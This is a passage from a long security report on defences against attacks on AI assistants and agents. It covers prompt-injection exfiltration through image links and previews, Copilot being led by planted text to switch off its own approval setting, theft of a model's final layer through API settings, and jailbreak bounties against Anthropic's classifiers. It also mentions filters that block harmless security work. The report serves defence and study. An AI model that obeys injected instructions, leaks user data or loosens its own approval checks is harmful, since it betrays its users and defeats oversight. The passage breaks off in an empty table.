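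Connected apps are the largest exception for organisations, because administrators choose which ones stay on. OpenAI advises them to avoid actions that change something in an app unless they're sure an attacker can't see the result. Adding a comment to a shared document, for instance, could deliver stolen text as effectively as a web request. Actions that only read from a trusted app carry less risk, though they still increase the amount of data an attacker could steal through an injection.

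Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the setting because it cuts off the outgoing part of his lethal trifecta with fixed rules. No AI model judges whether a request is suspicious, so an attacker can't manipulate one into approving it. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings must lack robust protection against a determined attacker. This inference is fair, since OpenAI conceded in its announcement that the industry hasn't yet fully addressed the risks of some network features. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, defended leaving the setting off by default, writing that it wasn't meant for everyone but that people at higher risk would find the loss of function worthwhile.

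Fixed rules protect only the routes they cover. The security company Check Point found that Lockdown Mode missed a route in ChatGPT's desktop app, which can show a working preview of a web page the model has written. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that crafted content in a preview could bypass the restrictions and send out chat data. OpenAI fixed this on 18 September 2026, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). The news coverage came about six weeks later.

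A second flaw involving previews became known in October. Mukul Goyal of the security company Parameter Labs showed that code in a shared chat could escape from the preview into the main ChatGPT page of any signed-in user who opened the chat. The code could then read the user's private chats and send them out in the address of an image. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, thought the $5,000 bounty rather low for such a serious flaw. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *ChatGPT* that OpenAI fixed it on 26 October.

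This theft exploited ordinary web bugs, including a Content Security Policy that trusted one outside site too much, and the attacker didn't have to mislead a model at the moment it happened. Safe Url is designed to catch addresses that the assistant tries to use, but an attacker whose code already runs in the page doesn't need the assistant. Rehberger had also used a web page preview to get data out of Copilot. Previews are useful because they run real code, but this gives an attacker many more ways to contact a server than an image does.

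### What other companies chose

Several other companies received reports of the same basic flaw. Rehberger told Microsoft on 8 April 2023 that Bing Chat had it. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* records a fix on 15 June, which allowed images to load only from a few of Microsoft's own sites.

Anthropic was faster, receiving a report about Claude on 12 July 2023, confirming it on 18 July and closing it on 26 July. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* (2023) describes how Claude stopped loading external images automatically and instead offered a button to show each one. Rehberger considered this fix imperfect, presumably because a user may still press the button, but it ended the automatic leak.

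Google handled the flaw differently in each product. *Hacking Google Bard*, on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes the flaw in Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Google already limited where Bard could load images from, but its list of allowed sources included a Google service that outsiders could use to collect data. Rehberger reported this on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a fix when he asked a month later. Bard still displayed images and the list hadn't changed, so he supposed that Google was now filtering data out of the image addresses.

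Rehberger found that the system instructions in Colab, a Google tool for writing and running code, simply told the model not to display pictures. An injection can override such an instruction. Google later fixed the leak, although Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* (2024) warns that some risks remain. A third product, AI Studio, had the flaw in 2024. Google gave Rehberger no date for a fix, so he raised the problem publicly with a Google employee. Within 24 hours, according to Embrace The Red, AI Studio was showing the text of the picture's code instead of the picture.

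PromptArmor reported to Slack on 14 August 2024 that a member of a workspace could plant text in a public channel and have Slack's assistant offer a colleague a link containing that colleague's private data. Slack replied on 19 August that there was too little evidence of a flaw, since members are meant to be able to search public channels. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack announced a patch on 21 August but didn't explain it. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The attack was less dangerous than one using an image that loads automatically, because it needed an account in the same workspace and a click from the victim.

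GitHub, which hosts software projects, twice restricted images in its assistant, Copilot Chat. In June 2024 it limited one version to images from trusted sites, as Willison noted. In June 2025 a researcher at Legit Security found that the version on GitHub's website could leak private code through GitHub's own image service, which the site's policy trusted. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that GitHub had turned off all images in Copilot Chat by 14 August.

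Salesforce sells agents, called Agentforce, that work with companies' customer records. On 28 July 2025, Noma Security reported that Salesforce's list of permitted picture sites still contained an address whose registration had expired, so anyone could have bought it. Salesforce recovered the address, corrected its list and, from 8 September, stopped agents from sending output to any site the customer hadn't approved, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Administrators now have to list every outside site their agents need, or the agents stop working properly, as TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* points out.

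| Product | Time to fix | Strength of the fix | Lost function |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first check (2023) | More than 8 months | Weak: some outside pictures still loaded, and the iPhone app had no check | Some pictures |
| Bing Chat (2023) | 68 days | Good, if none of the permitted sites passes data on | Pictures from other sites |
| Claude (2023) | 14 days | Stops automatic leaks, but the user can still click | One click per picture |
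| Bard (2023) | 30 days at most | Hard to judge, because Google didn't explain it | None that users could see |
| Slack's assistant (2024) | 7 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| GitHub Copilot Chat (2025) | About two months from discovery | Complete for pictures | All pictures |
| Salesforce Agentforce (2025) | 42 days | As good as each customer's list | Any outside site not on the list |

The time companies took to make these fixes didn't match the difficulty of the work. GitHub took about two months to switch pictures off, while Google did much the same for AI Studio within a day of the complaint becoming public. Of these fixes, GitHub's is the strongest against leaks through pictures, and it suits an assistant whose answers are mostly text and code. An agent that researches the web can't give up outgoing requests so easily, so companies that sell one need a rule for which addresses it may open.

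Anthropic faced this problem when it let Claude fetch web pages. Claude could open only addresses that the user had supplied or that had come from an earlier search or page, so it couldn't make one up. Willison, who described this rule in September 2025, liked it because ordinary software enforces it. He also noticed a weakness for developers who build on Claude. Many applications paste outside text into the user's message, and the rule treats any address in that message as the user's own.

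In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that letting Claude follow links from pages it had already fetched could also leak data. An attacker could learn a user's name, home city and employer from the links Claude followed on the attacker's site. Radware had publicly described the same weakness in ChatGPT six months earlier. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying its staff had already found the problem. It has since stopped Claude's fetching tool from following links in the pages it fetches, so the tool can open a page only if the user supplies the address or a search returns it.

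## Restricting features and permissions

Anthropic fixed that leak by removing a feature from Claude. This kind of fix is often quick and reliable, because nobody can attack a feature that no longer exists. But legitimate users lose the feature too, so the company has to weigh that loss against the harm the fix prevents.

### Two settings that revealed part of a model

Software companies use OpenAI's and Google's models through a programming interface, which has settings that the chat products lack. One, called logit bias, raises or lowers the odds of chosen tokens. A developer who wants only "yes" or "no" as an answer can use it to favour those two words. Another setting reports log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to the leading candidates for each token. A spam filter could use them to pass doubtful messages to a person.

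In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used two settings together, logit bias and token probabilities, to copy a model's final layer. A model scores every token in its vocabulary before choosing one, and GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. The final layer computes all these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, typically a few thousand long. The scores are therefore related to one another, and these relations reveal the length of the list and most of what the layer contains. The interface reported probabilities for only the top few tokens, but a customer could use logit bias to move other tokens into the top few and see their probabilities too.

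With OpenAI's permission, the team recovered the whole final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The copies matched the originals apart from a mathematical transformation that the attack can't determine. For two versions of GPT-3.5, the team spent $200 and $800 to find only the length of the internal list, and OpenAI confirmed the results. The team estimated that copying the full layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't try it.

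One layer is far from a working model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. The length of the internal list does give some indication of a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google kept secret. The harm was therefore modest, and a company would have been wrong to give up much to prevent it.

### What each defence would have cost

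Carlini and colleagues compared several defences, and each has a drawback:

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops it | Developers lose a way to control the model's output |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Stops it | Developers can ban words but can't favour them |
| Forbid using both settings in one request | Makes it about ten times dearer | The attack still works, and some developers need both |
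| Add noise to the scores | Stops it if there is enough noise | The model may become less useful |
| Limit logit-bias requests for each prompt | Stops it if the limit is low enough | The provider has to track requests across all its customers |
| Detect suspicious patterns of requests | Depends on the detector | Attackers have often evaded such detectors |
| Redesign the final layer | Stops it | The model becomes less efficient |

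Limiting requests is awkward in practice, although it seems the mildest of these restrictions. An attacker can spread requests over many accounts, so the provider would have to pool records of all its customers' requests, which endangers their privacy. The provider also can't base the limit on the length of the internal list, because the limit would reveal that length.

Removing logit bias is the surest fix. According to the team's web summary of *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Anthropic wasn't vulnerable because it had never offered the setting. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2024) independently reported the same flaw and agreed that removing logit bias would work, but warned that this could "seriously degrade the usefulness of the API". It added that removing only log probabilities leaves a slower attack possible,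 since a customer with logit bias can still work out the scores from a very large number of requests.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovers one layer of a model by combining two API settings, logit bias and log probabilities. The researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted requests that combined the two settings, which leaves most developers unaffected. A tenfold increase in the attack's cost gives small models little protection, because it raises the price from $20 to only $200. For GPT-3.5, it raises the estimated cost from $8,000 to $80,000, which is a lot to pay for one layer.

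Both companies have since withdrawn more. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, still listed both settings in October 2026 and allowed up to 20 log probabilities per token, but support depends on the model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop log probabilities whenever a model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason first, so they never report log probabilities. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, listed both settings as unsupported on reasoning models in July 2025.

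In July 2025, Dong's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* announced log probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud service. A developer, J_Kvt, later asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* why newer models didn't return them, and a reply on Google's forum said the omission was intentional for all the 3.x models. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that a classifier that relied on log probabilities had stopped working overnight.

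Neither company gave security as the reason, so these later changes may have little to do with the 2024 attack, but they do close off smaller leaks. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) showed that 20 log probabilities from a single request reveal the number format in which a model computes its scores. Other parts of an interface can leak too. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Willison, 2026) describes researchers who recovered models' hidden reasoning from encrypted blocks that the interfaces return to customers.

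### Coding assistants that could change their own rules

A coding assistant edits files and runs commands on a programmer's own computer, so a successful injection can do much more damage there than in a chat window. The first products relied on the model to act safely and on the user to approve risky steps.

GitHub Copilot, in Microsoft's code editor VS Code, asked before it ran a command but could edit files in the project folder without asking. One of those files held the project's settings, including an experimental setting that turned off all approval requests. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how text planted in a source file or web page could lead Copilot to change that setting and then run commands without asking, which gave the attacker control of the computer.

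Rehberger reported this on 29 June 2025, and at least two other researchers found it independently. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the issue, now listed as CVE-2025-53773, and it released a fix in August. MITRE's public record (2025) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that listed no known exploitation.

Each of Copilot's permissions looked reasonable on its own. Programmers want an assistant to edit files without constant interruption, and they want to approve commands. But the approval rule was stored in a file Copilot could edit, so permission to edit files was in effect permission to run any command. Rehberger found other files with the same problem, such as those listing tasks for the editor to run or tools for the assistant to use. Programmers often keep several assistants' settings in one folder, so one assistant could loosen the rules of another.

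A fix that protected only the reported setting would therefore have left other routes open. The first fix may have been too narrow. In a November 2025 post reproduced by Intruder, a researcher wrote that he had bypassed it and that Microsoft had released another fix, CVE-2025-64660.

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed a related mistake in Claude Code. When a programmer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the program read the project's settings before asking, and those settings could include a command to run at startup. If a programmer opened a stranger's project to review it, the stranger's command could run before the programmer answered. Anthropic received three reports of flaws in this early stage between mid-2025 and January 2026.

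Anthropic now waits for the user's consent before it reads or runs anything from the project's settings. The fix barely affects honest users because it only changes the order of two steps. Better training couldn't have prevented this, since the command ran without the model doing anything.

### How well user approval works

Rehberger preferred to fix Copilot by having a person approve every change to a file. Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, also defended approvals in 2025. According to The Stack, he had found that even the most resistant model he tested could be reliably tricked, and he wrote that people still needed to monitor the model's actions carefully.

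Asking users to approve actions protects them only if they read the requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests, and says that they paid less attention the more requests they saw. The 93% doesn't prove inattention, because most of what a coding assistant asks to do is harmless. A better measure would be how often users approve harmful requests, which Anthropic doesn't report. Its other figures are consistent with users changing how they supervise as they gain experience. Experienced users let Claude act without approval roughly twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often while it was working.

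Asking users to approve commands can suit a programmer who understands them, but it is a poor safeguard for an office worker who has never seen a command. Anthropic therefore didn't rely on such approvals in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work.

Software can also fake a user's consent. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the browser extension Claude for Chrome started some built-in tasks when the user clicked, but didn't check that a person had made the click. Another extension could fake the click and have Claude read the user's email. Manifold Security, the company that found the flaw, rated its severity as critical for users who had told Claude to act without asking and high for everyone else.

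Users can also be deceived. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. It looked like routine setup work, but one step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that detects instructions from strangers would not have caught this, because the instructions came from the user. Asking the user to approve each step would probably not have helped either, since someone who willingly pastes a prompt is likely to approve its steps. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what Claude could read and where it could send data would have stopped the theft.

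### Sandboxes and least privilege

Limits on features and permissions follow least privilege, an old rule of computer security that each program should get only the access its task requires. A sandbox enforces such limits from outside the program.

In Claude Code's sandbox, the assistant can read files and change those in the project folder, but it has no network access by default. Within these limits it can mostly work without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this cut approval requests by 84% in the company's own use. At that rate, a developer who used to see 50 requests a day would see eight, few enough that they might read each one. Unlike most restrictions, the sandbox made the product more convenient, because it replaced many small decisions with one boundary.

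A sandbox becomes inconvenient when a task needs something outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Impatient users could instead turn off all permission requests, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Auto mode is a compromise in which software approves the safer actions, but it still misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

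Claude Cowork has a stricter boundary. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has chosen, and the user's passwords stay outside. This caused more problems than Anthropic expected. In the first version the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the part that talks to the user outside, but code still runs inside. Customers' security teams also complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets them collect logs afterwards, which it admits is no substitute for live monitoring.

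An attacker could still get data out through an account on Anthropic's own service, which was on the list of permitted sites. Cowork needs that service, so Anthropic narrowed the permission instead of removing it. A program inside the virtual machine now lets through only requests that carry the session's own credentials. Anthropic concluded that allowing contact with a site means allowing the use of every function on it.

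Anthropic also noticed that the standard sandboxing tools had worked and that the part it had written itself had failed. Customers can have the same problem if they rely on a vendor's switch without knowing exactly what it turns off.

### Rovo's web-search switch

Rovo is an AI assistant from Atlassian, whose products Jira and Confluence store companies' task lists and internal documents. Administrators can switch off Rovo's web search for their whole organisation. Many people would reasonably assume that Rovo then has no contact with outside sites.

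PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that the switch disabled search but not the tool that opens search results. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file could still make Rovo send Jira tickets and Confluence pages to an attacker's site by opening an address. Rovo didn't ask for approval, and a user who returned to the conversation later saw only sensible suggestions about their tickets.

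PromptArmor reported the attack to Atlassian on 23 May 2026, received a case number two days later and wrote again on 4 June and 29 July. It published its findings on 5 August, when the attack still worked. The Hacker News (2026) found no sign of a fix three days later. It noted that PromptArmor was the only source for the claim that the setting failed, and that Atlassian doesn't say on its page about it whether the setting covers addresses that Rovo opens by itself. It also disputed PromptArmor's description of the attack as "zero-click", since the victim has to upload the file and ask Rovo for something.

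Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes another way to attack Rovo, using a link that opened it with the attacker's request already submitted. Varonis had earlier attacked Microsoft's Copilot in much the same way. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July and paid $6,000. Neither Varonis nor PromptArmor reports whether the fix affected the route PromptArmor had found.

Rovo is on by default in Atlassian's paid plans, and Varonis says organisations can't fully uninstall it. Administrators can block it for a particular product, but if a site runs several products from the Jira family, Rovo's search and chat stay available until the administrator has blocked it in all of them.

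Varonis advises customers to disconnect systems that Rovo doesn't need, block its access to legal, personnel and financial records, and turn off unused features. This advice is sound because Rovo can't send out a file it can't open, even if a setting meant to turn off a feature fails. But restricting access makes Rovo considerably less useful, since companies buy it to search everything in one place. An administrator who relies on a setting should test it by asking Rovo to do what the setting is meant to block, preferably with invented data.

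### Designs that hold when the model is fooled

Permissions that apply to a whole product are coarse. An email assistant needs to read strangers' messages and send mail, so least privilege alone can't restrict which messages may influence the mail it sends. Better models don't eliminate the risk either. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

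In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from. One model sees the user's request but never any outside text, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A second model extracts facts from the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, labels every value with its origin, and checks the labels against fixed rules before each action.

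Suppose a user asks the assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice and forward it to the accounts department. The first model writes a program that searches the mailbox, finds the invoice and sends it to the address listed for the department in the user's contacts. If the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to send the payroll file as well, the file is not sent, because the program has no step for sending it and the model that reads the email can't add one. If the address has to come from the email itself, the label shows that a stranger supplied it, and the rules can block the message or require the user's approval.

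The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and office chat. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an agent without defences. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive.

CaMeL's guarantee covers only actions, so a malicious email can still make a summary wrong. CaMeL also struggles when the plan depends on outside text, such as when a user asks the assistant to do whatever is on a list a colleague sent. Someone also has to write rules for every tool, and if those rules require the user to approve too many actions, approval fatigue returns.

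*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) offers developers six simpler designs, all based on one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. The paper works through ten example applications but doesn't measure how much usefulness each design costs. Three of the designs show the range:

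- **Action selector.** The model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. This suits a support bot that can reset a password or show an order, and it is very hard to attack, but the bot can't discuss what it finds.
- **Plan, then execute.** The agent fixes its list of steps before reading anything from outside. Planted text can't add a step, though it can still change the content of an email that the agent was already going to send.
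- **Dual model.** Willison proposed this division between a planning model and a reading model in 2023, and CaMeL builds on it.

The dual-model design fails if the planning model sees the reading model's free-form answers, because those may repeat the attacker's instructions. Anthropic warns of a similar danger in systems with several agents, where one agent reads web pages and another trusts its reports because they come from a fellow agent. Restricting the reports to a fixed format, such as a date or a choice from a list, removes most of this risk but loses any information that doesn't fit.

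Google has adopted part of the idea in Chrome. In December 2025 it described a second model that reviews each action the browser's agent proposes and can veto it. Google named CaMeL and the dual-model design as partial inspirations. The reviewing model sees a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. This gives weaker assurance than CaMeL's fixed rules because a model still makes the decision, but it lets the agent change its plan in response to what it reads, which a browser agent has to do on almost every page.

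## Training models and filters on the attacks that were found

Limits on tools and permissions do little against a jailbreak, because the harm is in the answer itself. They also don't make an agent less likely to follow a planted instruction. Companies therefore use some of the attacks they have collected for adversarial training of the model, and some to train a classifier that monitors it.

### The training cycle

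The work follows much the same cycle for jailbreaks and prompt injections:

1. Staff collect attacks that worked, from outside reports, their own testers and the monitoring of real use.
2. They group the attacks by strategy. Fifty prompts that each hide a forbidden request inside a story are fifty examples of one strategy.
3. A language model writes variants of each strategy, with different wording or a different forbidden request.
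4. Engineers retrain the model or classifier on the variants, mixed with harmless requests so that it doesn't learn to block everything unusual.
5. They run the new version on ordinary traffic to find out how many harmless requests it refuses and how much computing it needs.
6. If those costs are acceptable, the company releases the new version.
7. Staff watch for attacks that still get through and use them in the next round.

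In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples this cycle needs. Other researchers had broken leading defences within hours of their release, so the team proposed that companies put less effort into building a perfect filter and more into reacting quickly. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model summarised the strategy behind each example and tried to write 1,000 variants of the example. The team used the variants to train a classifier that reads the user's input.

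Attacks that used the same six strategies then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. The researchers also altered each strategy, as an attacker might after being blocked, and these altered attacks succeeded less than 1/15 as often as before. When the team used no variants, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when it used all of them. A simpler defence, in which a model wrote text patterns to block, worked well on the original strategies but much less well on the altered ones. OpenAI's filter for repeated words had failed in a similar way.

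The altered attacks in this experiment were not designed to beat the new classifier, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may find ways around it. The approach also assumes that the company notices a successful jailbreak and has time to respond. That assumption is reasonable if an attacker needs days of conversation to do harm, but not if a single answer is enough. Anthropic's filter of June 2026 blocked one reported technique within about two weeks, which shows roughly how fast a company can now react.

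### The first Constitutional Classifiers

A company can also start the cycle itself by generating attacks before anyone else does. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this to protect Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had first tried training the model to refuse attacks that had worked, but the refusals didn't carry over reliably to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code, so they trained separate classifiers instead.

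The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for which content is allowed and which is forbidden. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for every allowed and forbidden category. Software then translates and rewords them or puts them in the style of known jailbreaks. In a step called automated red teaming, another model creates new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The team also adds harmless requests written by contractors. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can add a rule and generate more training data without waiting for real examples.

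The first version used two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for Claude's answer. The output classifier updated its estimate of harm after every token, so it could stop an answer partway through, unlike Microsoft's safeguard in the SearchLeak case.

Anthropic tested a version of its classifiers that covered chemical weapons with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased compute use by 23.7% and the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. It is also an average over all of Claude's users. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase among people asking about chemistry, who are most likely to encounter this filter.

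### Two trials with human attackers

Generated prompts are a weaker test than people who want to win a prize. Anthropic ran two trials with outside participants, and their results differed. Its later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, blurs the two trials together by mentioning a single bug bounty in which one universal jailbreak was found.

The earlier trial was an invitation-only bounty on a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One seemed to succeed, but only because of a programming mistake that retraining the output classifier would not have fixed, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier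 had flagged the response.

This is a good result, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product. The trial showed that a very strict filter can resist determined attackers, but not that a usable one can.

The bounty looked for universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training needs reliable help with most of them. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues use this as a rough 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. Someone who needed detailed answers at ten steps would then have about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten (0.6¹⁰). The calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and the researchers present it only as an illustration.

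The later trial was a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid $55,000 in prizes.

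Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real product. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in practice it could have investigated users who kept setting them off and retrained the classifiers on their attacks. These are fair points, but the demonstration showed that many people working for a few days could defeat classifiers that aren't updated.

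### How each weakness shaped the next version

Further tests revealed two kinds of attack that the classifiers handled badly. In one, the attacker splits a request into pieces that each look harmless and has the model put them back together. In the other, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could understand it without the question. Some of the winning jailbreaks in the demonstration also used disguised wording. The old design was vulnerable to both kinds of attack because its output classifier did not have access to the question.

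These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two of them. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The team did not find this reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

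The team responded with a single classifier that reads the question and the answer together. They counted a break as serious if one attack got more than five of eight test questions answered in substantial detail. The rate of serious breaks fell by more than half, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four serious breaks, and a fall from four to two can easily happen by chance. The design still makes sense because it gives the classifier the information it was missing.

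The new classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair because a larger model now had to check every answer. The researchers therefore put a smaller classifier in front of it and sent the larger one only what the smaller one flagged. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't affect the user, so the small classifier can flag text on fairly weak evidence. It passed on about 10% of traffic. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the computing needed by a factor of 5.4. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the system, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

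By then the small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, because it still had to read everything. The team replaced it with a probe, which reuses calculations that Claude has already made. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of internal numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

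p_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

Here h_t is the list of internal numbers at token t, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In an example from the paper, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with only 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token.

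The probe was harder to train than this formula suggests, because it has to score an exchange token by token but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. If two conversations open with the same harmless sentences and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm for the shared opening. The researchers instead gave more weight to the points where the probe's estimate of harm was highest, so it could rate the opening as harmless without a large penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word couldn't stop an answer.

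The probe did almost as well as the large classifier on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers. The two tended to make different mistakes, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Anthropic argues that an attacker will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal numbers than its final answer. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the large classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. It refused 0.05% of requests, and Anthropic estimates that it added about 1% to computing.

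| Design | Computing compared with the old pair | Serious breaks per million attempts | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then the large one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and large classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is large and well supported. The last figure for breaks rests on a single success in about 198,000 attempts. The refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%, when Cunningham and colleagues measured a later version of the old design alongside the new ones. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares 0.05% with the 0.38% in its 2025 paper. The final system refused slightly more than the two before it, which Anthropic accepted because it needed much less computing.

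### Stricter filters for cybersecurity

Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, so a filter for chemical weapons can be strict without affecting many users. A strict cybersecurity filter would affect more of them, because programmers look for vulnerabilities in their own code every day. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cyberattacks and biology, it acknowledged that the classifiers were "stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes caught harmless requests.

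IT Brief New Zealand reports that debugging, patching and analysing malware count as harmless under Anthropic's rules. But the classifiers may still block such a request if they can't clearly tell that it is safe. Anthropic softened the effect by passing flagged requests to a weaker model. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that this happens in under 5% of cases, and that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing found no universal jailbreak. The 5% can't be compared directly with the earlier system's 0.05%, because it is an upper limit and a weaker answer is better than none. Still, it suggests that the earlier system's low refusal rate owed a good deal to the choice of subject.

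A separate classifier keeps working even if a jailbreak stops the model from refusing. In June, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic replied that the researcher had not disabled the classifiers. Anthropic also said that some of the published outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information.

### Training the model against prompt injection

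A classifier that screens for weapons content can look for forbidden material, but a prompt injection may contain none. "Send this file to the accounts department" is a normal request from a user but an attack when it comes from a stranger's email. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that filters placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss well-developed injections, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie and the filter often lacks the necessary context. The model has the user's request, so several companies train it to ignore injected instructions.

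*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. The team first generated a wide range of conversations in which an assistant used tools such as email and had access to invented private data. Automated attackers then added thousands of injections that had worked on the model. For each injection, the team needed an example of the model ignoring it and finishing the user's task. To get these examples, they added a warning to the prompt, let the model try again, and kept only the answers that a classifier judged to be faithful to the user. They then trained Gemini on the results and added reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good behaviour.

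The team then let three automated attack methods adapt to the new model. Each tried to steal a passport number through an email tool, which had been part of the training, or a calendar tool, which had not:

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
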